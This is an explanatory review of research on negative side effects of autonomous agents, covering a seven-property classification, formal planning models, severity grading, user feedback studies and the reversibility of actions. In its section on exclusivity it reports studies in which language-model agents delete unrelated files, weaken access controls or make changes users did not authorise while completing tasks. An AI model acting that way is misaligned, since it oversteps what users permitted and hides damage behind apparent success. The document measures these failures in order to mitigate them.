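# Classifying the negative side effects of autonomous agents and choosing how to mitigate them

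## Negative side effects and the seven properties used to sort them

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an autonomous agent's actions that occurs alongside the intended ones. For example, a self-driving car might take its passenger across town on time but soak a pedestrian on the way, or a robot might push a box to the right corner of a room but leave dirt on the rug. Researchers in automated planning (the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal) are interested in these effects because no designer can list in advance everything an agent might disturb once it is in use.

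The remedy for a negative side effect depends on the kind of effect. A manufacturer is unlikely to recall a car for splashing people, but a car that fails to recognise a construction worker's hand signals may have to come off the road. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) sorts the effects by seven properties: severity, reversibility, avoidability, frequency, stochasticity, observability and exclusivity. The 2020 version was a preprint, and the final version appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2022.

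### What counts as a negative side effect

The survey's definition applies to agents in the "open world", meaning surroundings that nobody has fully described to the agent. Negative side effects usually result from a gap in the agent's knowledge. The agent plans with a model and an objective that cover only part of the world its actions affect. Driving fast through a puddle is the best plan for a car that minimises travel time, because its model does not account for splashing pedestrians. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

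The survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues excludes harm that an attacker causes on purpose, for instance by deceiving a car's sensors, and effects that developers foresee or detect during development and deal with before release. It covers effects that people discover after deployment, because the surroundings differ from those the developers expected, because an upgrade changed something, or because users live differently from the development team. In South Korea, for example, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor, a problem that came to light only once people in Asia were using the product.

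Because the survey leaves out effects that developers have already handled, whether an effect counts as a negative side effect depends on a product's history as well as on what happens in the world. Once engineers add the splashing to the next version of the car's model, the same splash no longer counts. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), a longer technical article, includes this condition in its definition with the phrase "undesired, unmodeled effects". *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also requires the effect to be immediate. That suits a method that learns from feedback on single actions, but it excludes slow harms, such as a recommender system's influence on its users' health, which the survey names as a subject for future work. The survey's wider definition is more useful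 for classification because it makes no assumption about which effects a method can handle.

A side effect does not prove that the agent has the wrong objective. A value alignment problem exists when an agent's objective does not match human values, and Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that misaligned systems are more likely to cause side effects. In their counterexample from Boston, self-driving cars programmed to avoid obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not leave the street. The passengers wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds, which the developers later added. They also argue that a user may learn that a side effect is unavoidable and decide to keep the system as it is, so the effect continues without any conflict over aims.

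The seagull example does separate missing knowledge from wrong objectives, but it is an odd example of a side effect. The car failed to get on with its task, but it harmed nothing around it, except perhaps the traffic behind it. The puddle example is clearly a side effect, but someone could object that an objective that ignores pedestrians' clothes is misaligned by definition. Whether the survey's claim holds for the puddle therefore depends on what "aligned" means. The claim holds if the agent's objective need only match the task the user had in mind. If the objective must match everything the user cares about, most side effects that come from an incomplete objective are also alignment failures.

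In *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, a talk at the SafeAI workshop, Ashton (2022) complained that AI researchers had left the term "side effect" vague and proposed a definition that starts from intent, as medicine and criminal law do. The intended outcomes of a policy include every intermediate outcome they require, so someone who wants an omelette also intends to break the eggs. Anything else the policy causes is a side effect. An intended outcome that fails to occur is something different, perhaps an "adverse outcome", and the stalled cars in Boston would be an example.

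Ashton's rule fits less easily with the survey when an effect is unavoidable. He concludes that side effects "cannot be necessary for intended outcomes to occur". Taken literally, this would mean that unavoidable effects are not side effects. If the agent can reach its goal only by crossing the rug, the dirt would be part of the plan. On a narrower reading, the dirt is still a side effect, because crossing the rug is a step towards the goal but the dirt does not help the box arrive. Only the narrower reading is consistent with the survey, which classifies side effects as avoidable or unavoidable.

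### The agent's model, its policy and its trajectory

Formal work on side effects usually describes the agent with a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts. The *states* are the situations the agent can be in, such as "column 3, row 7, pushing the box, on bare floor". The *actions* are the moves available to it. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state; many researchers instead use costs, which the agent tries to keep low. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

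A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. One policy can lead to many trajectories because the same action may have different outcomes.

In the technical article, Saisubramanian and colleagues tested their methods on two small problems, both set on 15-by-15 grids. In the box-pushing problem, a robot has to bring a box to a goal square as fast as it can, and every action takes one unit of time. The state consists of the robot's position, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface under it. Pushing the box over one type of surface causes a severe side effect, with a penalty of 10. Pushing it over another type causes a mild one,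 with a penalty of 5, and the rest of the floor causes none. In the article's illustration, the vulnerable surface is a rug and the side effect is dirt.

In the driving problem, a car has to reach its destination at the lowest cost, where each move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Crossing a puddle at high speed spatters water, which counts as severe (penalty 10) if a pedestrian is nearby and mild (penalty 5) if not. The state consists of the car's position, its speed, and whether there is a puddle and a pedestrian close by. The researchers made five versions of each problem, varying features such as the starting point and where damage can occur.

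The agent's original model contains the times and costs but none of the penalties. The robot therefore takes the quickest route, even if it crosses a rug, and the car has no reason to slow down. Slowing down for a single puddle would add 1 to the cost of the trip and avoid a penalty of 5 or 10, but the two numbers may be in different units, such as minutes of pushing and the price of cleaning a rug. The values 5 and 10 are settings of the experiment, not measurements of people's annoyance.

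### The formal definition

The technical article defines a negative side effect as an event that occurs with probability N(ζ, E) when the agent follows a finite trajectory ζ in an environment E. The trajectory is a sequence ζ = (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ), where each s is a state and each a is the action the agent takes there. The agent may know nothing about N.

In the box-pushing problem, N is 1 for any trajectory that takes the box across the rug and 0 for any that goes around it. If someone rolls up the rug, N becomes 0 for both kinds of trajectory even though the robot moves as before, so the function has to include the environment. Values between 0 and 1 represent the probability of a side effect. The survey describes a robot that sometimes slips while pushing a box and scratches the wall in 20% of its slips. N is 0.2 for a trajectory with one slip and, if the scratches are independent, 1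 − 0.8², or 0.36, for a trajectory with two. An agent that can do several kinds of damage has a separate function for each kind.

This formula does not capture whether side effects are undesired, so Saisubramanian and colleagues add a second function, the penalty function. It assigns a penalty to the side effects of a trajectory in an environment and has the user's tolerance as a parameter. Two households with the same robot and the same rug have the same N but may have very different penalties. Separating the two functions is sensible because a camera over the rug could show how often dirt appears but not how much the owner minds.

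N covers whole trajectories, which many methods cannot handle. The technical article calls a side effect *Markovian* if it appears immediately after an action, so that the current state and action determine its probability. Dirt on the rug is an example. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects* (Srivastava, 2023), a master's thesis from IIIT Hyderabad, describes a non-Markovian case in which a passenger tolerates an occasional splash but not splashing at one puddle after another. The car's state does not include a count of earlier splashes, so the current state and action do not determine how bad the next one is.

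Some side effects cannot be identified even from one agent's whole trajectory. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) consider warehouse robots that carry large shelves. One robot in a narrow corridor does no harm, but several at once block the way for people. The researchers therefore attach the penalty to the joint state of all the robots and then have to work out how much of it to assign to each one.

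### The seven properties

The properties and values below come from the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues, as do most of the examples. The exceptions are the examples for avoidability and exclusivity, which apply the survey's definitions to the box-pushing problem.

| Property | What it describes | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the effect is | A range from mild to safety-critical, which means bad enough to justify suspending the system until its designers have reworked it | A car fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals: safety-critical |
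| Reversibility | Whether the agent or someone else can undo the effect | Reversible or irreversible | A robot leaves marks on a wall, and a person can paint over them: reversible |
| Avoidability | Whether some policy completes the task without the effect | Avoidable or unavoidable | The rug fills the whole width of the room between the box and its goal: unavoidable |
| Frequency | How often the effect occurs across the situations in which people use the agent | Common or rare | The robot works in rooms where rugs cover most of the floor: common |
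| Stochasticity | Whether the effect always follows from its triggering conditions | Deterministic or probabilistic | One slip in five ends in a scratch on the wall: probabilistic |
| Observability | Whether the agent can perceive the effect or the conditions that trigger it | Full, partial or unobserved | The robot perceives the scratch it has made, even if it has no information that scratches are unwelcome: observed |
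| Exclusivity | Whether the effect prevents the agent from completing its task | Prevents completion or does not | The box reaches the goal and the rug is dirty: does not prevent completion |

Almost all of these values depend on the agent or the setting as well as the effect, so a classification needs to name the agent and the setting along with the damage. Observability depends on the agent's sensors and on what its state representation includes. An effect can be rare over all uses of a product and still be a daily nuisance in a few homes. Avoidability depends on the place and on the agent's abilities. The survey's example of an unavoidable effect is a trip on which every road has puddles, but the car in the driving problem can cross a puddle slowly without splashing anyone, so it can avoid the effect on the same roads.

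The properties also overlap. Srivastava explains exclusivity as meaning that either the side effect occurs or the agent completes its task, but not both. If so, any policy that is certain to complete the task avoids the effect, and the effect can be unavoidable only where no such policy exists. Some combinations of values in the table therefore describe a task that can't be reliably completed more than a side effect, and the survey does not claim that the seven properties vary independently.

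Exclusivity matters most for whether anyone notices a side effect. An agent that gets stuck draws attention to the problem, but when an agent finishes its task, its owner has little reason to look for damage. According to the survey, side effects of this second kind are hard to identify at design time. Evaluators have run into the same difficulty with software agents, which use a large language model to edit files or send messages on a user's behalf. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success". A coding agent completes a harmless request but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls along the way, and the apparent success may reassure the user.

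*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures a closely related problem, which is how often agents make changes that the user has not authorised. It tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks and compared every change an agent made with those the user had authorised. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included an unauthorised change. Among runs that met the user's goal, the share was 12.8%, but that figure is inflated by 45 tasks with ambiguous instructions, where the agent should have asked the user and had no goal to miss. Excluding those tasks lowers the share to 4.1%. The test counts unauthorised changes whether or not they do harm, so some of these remaining runs may include only changes that the user would not have minded.

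### Where the scheme comes from and who has used it

Saisubramanian and her co-authors drew the seven properties from their own reading of the literature. Their survey reports no written rules for assigning a case to a category and no test of whether two people would give the same effect the same values. They also opened a public repository of incidents from news articles and scientific reports, but they do not describe deriving the properties from it. Their stated purpose was to help researchers design better methods, and they use the seven properties as the columns of a table comparing ten mitigation methods.

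*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) derived its categories from incidents instead. Its researchers collected publicly documented agent failures from 2016 to 2026, started with a random subset, and revised their categories over repeated rounds. The categories therefore reflect failures that happened, but also the biases of the public record, which the researchers say may overrepresent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism. The survey's scheme is slanted toward the needs of people who build planning algorithms. They need to know about stochasticity and observability, which a homeowner with a dirty rug would probably not have considered.

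Few people outside the authors' circle appear to have used all seven properties. Ashton's slides cite the scheme as a taxonomy of mitigation techniques and list six properties, leaving out exclusivity. Srivastava's thesis restates all seven and uses five to define the side effects it studies, which are frequent, deterministic, avoidable, and serious but not safety-critical, and which do not obstruct the task. It gives no value for reversibility or observability. The thesis shows that the scheme can describe a research problem, but it is not an independent test of the scheme, since Srivastava thanks Saisubramanian for help with the research.

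Researchers who study software agents have drawn up their own schemes. *AURA-Eval* (2026) rates actions by factors including the intensity of the harm, the number of people or files affected, the vulnerability of those harmed, and reversibility; most of these would fall under severity in the survey. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates failures by scope, reversibility, the agent's degree of autonomy, and whether anyone could detect the problem before it does harm. It states that these ratings are the authors' own illustrative assessments. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi consider only reversibility and divide it into five levels. The survey does not appear in their review of earlier work or in the reference list of *Task Success Is Not Enough*. Waghmare and Sufi had planned to have three people rate the same tools independently, but the study had a single reviewer, one of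 the two authors, who worked with an AI's suggestions.

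## Grading how severe an effect is

In their survey, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar tie the severity of a side effect to the response it calls for. People can largely ignore a mild effect, while a safety-critical one justifies suspending the system. Effects between these extremes should be reduced, but they do not justify suspending the system in the meantime.

The survey conjectures that most side effects belong in this middle range. It doesn't base this on a count, which would be difficult to make because owners seldom report trivial damage and journalists prefer serious incidents. Saisubramanian and colleagues designed both of the methods in their technical article for effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, so the methods have a narrower use if such effects are less common than conjectured.

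Whether an effect belongs in the middle range or the safety-critical one depends on how disruptive it would be to suspend the system, as well as on the harm. Changing the reward function of a deployed system requires extensive evaluation because the change may introduce new risks, and Saisubramanian and colleagues consider that remedy better suited to safety-critical effects. Some systems are easier to withdraw. The incident repository at Oregon State University describes a November 2020 update to Facebook's content moderation software, after which the software mistakenly blocked advertisements from many small businesses in the United States and Canada. If Facebook could have gone back to the previous version with little disruption, suspending the update would have been a reasonable response. The effect would then count as safety-critical even though nobody was in physical danger, because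 the survey defines the category by the response.

The repository also lists a Roomba that chips paint. The damage is cosmetic if the paint is modern, but in an old house with lead paint, the chips are a health hazard to a toddler on the floor.

### From a grade to a penalty

The penalty function converts a severity label such as "mild" into a number that a planning algorithm can use. Saisubramanian and colleagues write this function as R_N,θ(ζ, E), where θ is the user's tolerance and takes one of a fixed set of values, which could be just "relaxed" and "strict". The definition does not specify how θ affects the penalty. The experiments use the same penalties throughout, so all simulated users are equally bothered by a dirty rug.

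The penalties make sense only within one experiment. In the puddle problem, a mild splash has a penalty of 5. In a second driving problem, with potholes, a shallow pothole gives the passenger a bumpy ride (penalty 2), while a deep one may also damage the car, a severe effect with a penalty of 5. A second version of the box-pushing problem has a penalty of 5 both for pushing the box over a rug and for knocking over a vase, although a rug is easier to clean than a vase is to mend.

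How much the exact number matters depends on how the algorithm uses it. When the agent learns from feedback, it puts its assigned task ahead of avoiding side effects. It first considers only policies that stay within the slack, which is the loss in task performance that the user accepts to reduce side effects. Among these, it chooses the policy with the lowest expected penalty. Multiplying every penalty by 100 would not change that choice, because only the ratios between penalties matter. With penalties of 5 and 10, the agent treats one splash near a pedestrian as exactly as bad as two splashes on an empty street.

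This ranking also means that a designer cannot represent a safety-critical effect with a very large penalty. If avoiding a collision would delay the car by more than the slack allows, the agent will accept the collision, whether its penalty is 10 or 10 million. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that, for safety-critical effects, the agent may have to minimise side effects before it optimises its task.

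The absolute size of the penalty does matter when a person considers changing the surroundings instead. In the article's formula, the value of a change is the reduction in penalty minus the cost of the change, with both in the same units. Filling a pothole costs 2, spread over many trips. For a car that crosses each pothole once per trip, filling a deep one is worth 5 − 2 = 3, and filling a shallow one is worth 2 − 2 = 0. If the researchers had given the bumpy ride a penalty of 3, filling the shallow pothole would also have been worthwhile. The formulation also includes a tolerance threshold, a numerical version of the line below which people can ignore an effect. The person changes the surroundings only if the total penalty exceeds this threshold.

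An average penalty can hide a rare disaster. When the agent cannot distinguish two situations in which the same action does different amounts of harm, Saisubramanian and colleagues use the expected penalty, weighted by how likely each situation is. If the car cannot detect pedestrians and one is nearby at a fifth of all puddles, the expected penalty for driving through fast is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. But an action that usually has a penalty of 5 and once in a thousand times has a penalty of 1,000 also has an expected penalty of about 6. The average is adequate for judging splashes, but anyone deciding whether to suspend the system needs to know that a penalty of 1,000 is possible.

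### Asking users what they tolerate

*Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) reports a user study that tested whether people accept side effects. The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, to answer a preliminary questionnaire. They invited 300 of these people to complete two surveys, one about a robot vacuum cleaner and one about a self-driving car. Each survey produced 183 valid responses.

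The vacuum cleaner in the study sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The car drove fast through potholes, which made the ride bumpy, and braked harshly at stop signs, which jerked the passengers. The researchers considered none of these side effects safety-critical.

Participants rated their tolerance as low, medium or high, and their ratings varied with the person and the severity of the effect. They would generally tolerate mild to moderate effects but wanted the system to reduce them as much as possible. The survey's lowest range therefore seems narrower than it did at first, because someone who tolerates an effect may still want the manufacturer to work on it.

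The study also distinguished three levels of trust. People with low trust did not believe the system could do its job. People with medium trust minded the side effects if the system failed to adapt over time, while people with high trust did not mind them. The middle level makes it hard to give an effect a permanent grade, because the same bump may be acceptable in the first week and a reason to distrust the car after six months. Saisubramanian concluded only that side effects could affect users' trust.

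Participants also said they were willing to help the system by giving it feedback, marking out the areas where it can operate safely, and rearranging its surroundings. Saisubramanian described feedback as the simplest of these. The result is encouraging because most methods for the middle range of severity need this kind of help. However, agreeing to help in an online survey takes less effort than repeatedly correcting a vacuum cleaner at home.

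People also generally accepted slower behaviour, such as a longer route that avoids the potholes. They were more positive about this for the car than for the vacuum cleaner, which Saisubramanian attributed to human drivers also taking detours to avoid bumpy roads. This supports the use of slack, but it does not show how many extra minutes a passenger would accept.

All three effects in the study fall on the person who owns or rides in the machine. The study did not include pedestrians, whom the car may splash. The penalty function has the same gap because its tolerance parameter belongs to the user, and a passenger in a hurry may readily tolerate splashing a pedestrian. Harsh braking also affects people outside the study, since a driver following the car has reason to be less tolerant of it than the passenger.

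Safety engineers start with the people a system could harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that safety has to centre on the absence of harm to others, including harm from a system that works exactly as its makers intended. In one of the report's examples, a self-driving car changing lanes to make a turn must not cross a lane boundary if this would force any other road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The limit is set for people outside the car, regardless of what the passenger would tolerate. A designer who prefers penalties could similarly ask pedestrians how much they mind being splashed and use their answers to set the penalty for splashing them.

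### Strict and lenient approval

Even if everyone agreed on the penalties, few people could state one for every action in every situation. It is simpler for the agent to propose an action and a person to approve or reject it. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this with a strict reviewer, who rejects every action that causes a side effect, and a lenient reviewer, who rejects only actions with severe effects.

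The agent picks combinations of state and action at random, never the same one twice, and asks about each. It records a penalty of 0 for an approved action. For a rejected action it records a fixed penalty, which the researchers set to the highest penalty in the problem, in this case 10. A statistical model then extends the answers to situations the agent did not ask about. With the penalties from the box-pushing and puddle problems, the answers lead to these values:

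| Effect of the action | Actual penalty | Recorded after strict feedback | Recorded after lenient feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Severe | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Strict feedback worked well when the agent could avoid side effects altogether. With 500 queries, it greatly reduced the average penalty, as did an idealised form of feedback that gives the exact penalty for each action the agent asks about. Exaggerating the mild effects does no damage in this case, because a route without any rejected action also causes no harm. Lenient feedback did less well because the agent never learned that the mild effects were unwelcome, so it had no reason to avoid them.

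Strict feedback performed worse when side effects were unavoidable, because the agent had to choose between harms it had recorded as equal. The researchers could test this only in the box-pushing problem, because the car in the driving problem can always slow down. They removed every harmless path to the goal and set the slack at 15% of the expected cost of the task.

Suppose the robot can reach the goal by crossing either three squares of a surface where the effect is severe or four where it is mild, and the slack allows both routes. The actual penalties are 30 for the severe route and 20 for the mild one, so the mild route is better. After strict feedback, the robot calculates penalties of 30 and 40 and takes the severe route. After lenient feedback, it calculates 30 and 0 and correctly takes the mild route.

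Lenient feedback does not always work either. If a household never complains about small marks, the robot may leave many of them. When the choice is between one severe square and five mild ones, the actual penalties are 10 and 25, but the robot has recorded 10 and 0, so it takes the mild squares and does more damage in total.

A reviewer who could answer "harmless", "mild" or "severe" would avoid both mistakes, provided somebody had set sensible penalties for mild and severe harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that their framework allows several levels of approval and that they used two for simplicity. They also tested feedback from a person who watches the agent and corrects it. When every available action does some harm, the person chooses the least harmful one, so the agent gets a comparison without anyone having to assign a number to the harm.

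The simulated reviewers applied their rules without mistakes. Real people answer slowly and sometimes wrongly, as the article acknowledges, and they may find it hard to judge a single action without seeing what the agent does before and after it. Classifying a splash as mild or severe also takes judgement, and the article leaves the lenient reviewer's threshold to be set for each problem.

Many methods do not distinguish degrees of harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared their approach with seven earlier ones and found only one, by Krakovna and colleagues (2019), that can handle side effects of different magnitudes. Grading severity finely is of little use if the mitigation method treats every effect alike.

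### Hazard categories and the Hazard Risk Index

Engineers who assess dangerous equipment have long graded severity with fixed categories. Khlaaf proposed a version for general-purpose AI models, based on MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard of the US Department of Defense, and on earlier work about language models that write code. The report dates from March 2023, though it reached a preprint server only in June 2026. Its four categories cover harm to people, to the environment and to assets:

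| Category | People | Environment | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability or direct harm | Significant, irreversible impact | Significant loss |
| 2. Critical | Incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; consequential errors for many people | Significant, reversible impact | Considerable loss |
| 3. Major | Injury, or consequential errors for a few people | Reversible impact | Moderate loss |
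| 4. Minor | Injury or consequential errors without long-term harm | Minimal impact | Negligible loss |

These categories describe what happens, while the survey's grades describe what to do about it, so the two can rank the same effect differently. A splashed pedestrian would probably come under category 4, and a death caused by a missed hand signal under category 1, which matches the survey's grading. The blocked advertisements are harder to place. If being cut off from customers counts as a consequential error, the number of businesses affected puts the effect in category 2, just below death and permanent disability. The survey's scale has no rule about numbers, so a classifier has to decide whether a small harm to thousands of people is mild. With an outcome scale, the classifier at least has to consider how many people the effect reaches.

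This scale includes reversibility in its definition of severity. A significant environmental impact is critical if it is reversible and catastrophic if it is irreversible. Human harms follow a similar pattern, with permanent disability at the top and injuries without long-term harm at the bottom. Anyone who takes a severity grade from this scale and then adds a separate mark for irreversibility therefore counts the same fact twice.

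The scale also has no obvious place for small but permanent damage. A permanent scratch on a cheap table would presumably count as minor because the loss is negligible. The survey treats severity and reversibility as separate properties, so it can classify the scratch as both mild and irreversible. Saisubramanian and colleagues rely on this separation in their experiments, where the agent cannot undo any of the side effects, including the mild ones. Separate ratings are more useful for choosing a mitigation method, because some methods depend on whether the agent can return to an earlier state, however minor the damage.

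Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and a risk as the combination of a hazard's severity and its probability. The Hazard Risk Index expresses this combination as a code, with a number for the severity category and a letter for the frequency: A (frequent), B (probable), C (occasional), D (remote) or E (improbable). In one example from Khlaaf's report, a skin cancer classifier is more likely to miss a cancer on skin that is not white because its training data do not properly represent some groups of people. The example has the code 2B, meaning critical and probable.

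Assessors use the index to decide which hazards to deal with first. After each round of mitigation they recalculate the codes, and they repeat this until no unacceptable risk remains. Unlike an expected penalty, the code shows severity and frequency separately. The everyday splash might be 4A and the one-in-a-thousand disaster 1D, even if their expected penalties are the same.

Khlaaf describes the index as based on the product of probability and severity, but a number cannot be multiplied by a letter, so deciding whether a frequent nuisance (4A) should come before an improbable catastrophe (1E) still takes judgement. The frequency letter is also hard to assign for AI systems. Engineers have measured failure rates for many hardware parts, but the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns. Khlaaf calls the probability of failure in such systems an open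 problem and leaves estimating likelihoods to future research.

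## Finding out whether an effect can be undone

Saisubramanian and colleagues count a side effect as reversible even if the agent needs someone else to undo it. For example, marking a wall is reversible because a person can paint over the marks. Breaking a vase is irreversible no matter how skilful the robot is.

Counting outside help makes a lot of damage reversible, but whether an effect can be undone then depends on people as well as on the agent. The robot can't repaint the wall, but its owner can, with a tin of paint and an afternoon's work. If she rents the flat, she has to repaint before the landlord's inspection, because doing it afterwards won't get her deposit back. Breaking the vase can also be undone if it was mass-produced, since she can buy another from the same shop, but a new vase doesn't make up for one that a grandmother made.

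The label "reversible" is therefore of little use unless the classifier also notes who can undo the effect, how long they have, how much effort or money it takes and whose situation it restores. Who can undo the effect matters when choosing a mitigation method. Relative reachability, for example, penalises an agent for making states unreachable to itself, so it treats a wall that the robot can't repaint as irreversible damage, like the vase.

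### The formal test

Researchers in automated planning have a precise test of reversibility. It applies to actions, so someone first has to work out which action caused the damage. A planning model describes each state by the values of a set of variables, such as a truck's location. Every action has *preconditions*, which are the values that must hold before the agent can take it, and *effects*, which are the values it sets. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, write γ(s, a) for the state that results from taking action a in state s. The action is reversible in s if some sequence of actions π leads back to s:

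γ(γ(s, a), π) = s

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) brings several versions of the test into one framework. The versions differ in which starting states they cover and in whether one undo plan has to work for all of them. φ is a logical formula, such as "location C is free", that picks out a set of states.

| Starting states | The undo plan may differ from state to state | One undo plan for all of them |
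|---|---|---|
| Those that satisfy φ | φ-reversible | Uniformly φ-reversible |
| Every state in which the agent can take the action | Universally reversible | Universally uniformly reversible |

Chrpa and colleagues illustrate the versions with delivery trucks. Suppose one-way roads lead from A to B, B to C and C to A. A truck that has driven from A to B can get back by driving to C and then to A. This works wherever the packages are, because driving has no preconditions or effects that involve them. The drive from A to B is therefore universally uniformly reversible. If the road from C to A closes and no other route leads back, the drive becomes universally irreversible.

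They then add the rule that a truck may enter a location only if that location is free. Driving from A to B now requires B to be free but places no condition on C, and the two-step plan fails whenever C is occupied. The drive is still uniformly φ-reversible when φ includes "C is free".

A second truck at C would not necessarily trap the first one. The second truck could drive to A, the first to C, the second to B, the first to A, and the second back to C. After these five moves, both trucks are where they started. If the second truck is sometimes at C and sometimes away, the first truck can get back in both cases, but no single plan works in both. If the second truck has broken down at C, the first can't get back until somebody tows the broken truck away.

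Chrpa and colleagues proved a general rule behind this example. Under mild conditions, an action is universally uniformly reversible exactly when some undo plan involves only variables in the action's preconditions. A plan that relies on or changes any other variable will fail from some starting state. The rule makes the search much smaller, since a planner can ignore variables outside the preconditions.

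Actions that erase information can be hard to undo. If a robot paints every wall white, a blue wall and a green wall end up in the same state. No fixed undo plan can restore both, and someone who finds a white wall can't tell which colour to repaint it. The same is true of a program that overwrites a file without checking what was in it. A record of the old colour or a copy of the old file often makes the effect reversible, but it has to exist before the agent acts.

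The condition γ(γ(s, a), π) = s is strict, because every variable has to return to its old value, even those nobody cares about. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) also considers a looser test: whether the agent can always get back to a state at least as good as the old one. This test is usually more sensible for side effects, since the owner of a marked wall, for example, won't mind if the new paint is fresher than the old.

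These tests have been used in cloud computing, where an administrator who deletes a virtual disk by mistake loses all the data on it. In *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013) modelled the effects of each operation that a cloud provider offers and checked which ones an administrator could undo. If an operation fails the check, the check also identifies the properties that prevent undoing it, so the system can warn the administrator beforehand. For the other operations, a planner works out the steps back to an earlier state.

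### How hard the test is to run

Finding an undo plan is itself a planning problem, with the old state as the goal, and it is no easier than planning in general. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Every known method for solving them can take exponential time in the worst case.

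An action with uncertain outcomes is *weakly* reversible if, after each possible outcome, the agent has some chance of getting back to the earlier state, and *strongly* reversible if it is sure to get back eventually. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) works out how hard it is to decide whether an action is reversible in each sense. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) does the same for whole types of action, such as "load any package into any truck". Checking a type once would save a planner from checking every package and truck separately.

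| What the planner has to decide | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is an action with a certain outcome reversible? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is an action with uncertain outcomes weakly reversible? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it strongly reversible? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is it strongly reversible with one undo policy for all starting states? | At least as hard as EXPTIME, at most NEXPTIME |
| Is a type of action reversible, for a known set of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
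| Is a type of action reversible, for any set of objects and any condition φ? | Undecidable |
| Is a type of action universally uniformly reversible? | PSPACE-complete |

EXPTIME-complete problems provably need exponential time in the worst case, and no algorithm can solve every instance of an undecidable problem. The last row shows that the strictest kind of reversibility is no harder to check for a type of action than for a single action. For example, if unloading undoes loading for one package and one truck, it does so for every package and truck.

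Strong reversibility is difficult to achieve with one policy for the same reason as in the white wall example. The policy chooses its next action from the current state alone. If the routes back to two different starting states pass through the same intermediate state, nothing in that state shows which starting state the policy should return to.

These results describe the worst case, and real problems are often easier. Daum and colleagues found that planners were often effective on competition benchmarks and a cloud management application. They avoided checking each starting state separately by using contingent planning, in which the agent doesn't know its exact starting state and can choose its actions based on what it observes.

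### What it costs to get back

An action can count as reversible under the formal test even when undoing it would cost too much. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, therefore give every action a cost and look for an undo plan within a budget. In their example, a shopping agent searches for an item, adds it to the cart and places an order. The agent can cancel the order until it ships, but after that it has to return the item. A return costs 10, and every other action costs 1. Adding an item sometimes fails because the product has become unavailable.

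The agent can undo adding an item at a cost of 1. If the addition worked, removing the item returns the agent to where it started, and if it failed, searching again does.

Placing an order costs more to undo, because the agent has to get back to the state where the item is in the cart. Before shipping, it has to cancel the order, search for the item and add it again, at a cost of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. After shipping, it has to return the item instead of cancelling, so the cost is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. These figures assume that adding the item works the first time. Because adding can fail any number of times, a budget of 12 makes it possible to undo the order, but no finite budget guarantees it.

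Much of this cost comes from the strict definition. A customer who regrets an order rarely wants the item back in her cart. If an empty cart is just as good, undoing the order costs 1 before shipping and 10 after, and the agent never enters the loop of failed attempts. The looser test of Daum and colleagues would probably match the customer's view better, but someone has to specify which states she considers as good as the old one.

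Canonaco and colleagues suggest using the budgets to decide when an agent should ask for permission. The agent could act on its own when a small budget guarantees the undo, and check with a person before an action that is irreversible, is only weakly reversible, or needs too large a budget to guarantee the undo. This rule is reasonable for anything the model covers. The guarantee behind strong reversibility depends on what planners call fairness, the assumption that an agent that keeps trying an action will eventually see each of its possible outcomes. A discontinued product breaks this assumption, since no number of attempts will put it back in the cart.

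Canonaco and colleagues also tried their method on 1,871 actions from 20 benchmark domains with uncertain outcomes. They certified 900 actions as weakly reversible. For 383 of these, they found an undo plan with a guaranteed maximum cost. When every action costs 1, the median maximum was 1, or a single step. For another 506, they found a plan that is sure to work eventually but has no maximum cost, though 504 of those actions come from a single domain. They proved 158 actions irreversible and could not classify the remaining 813, or 43% of the total.

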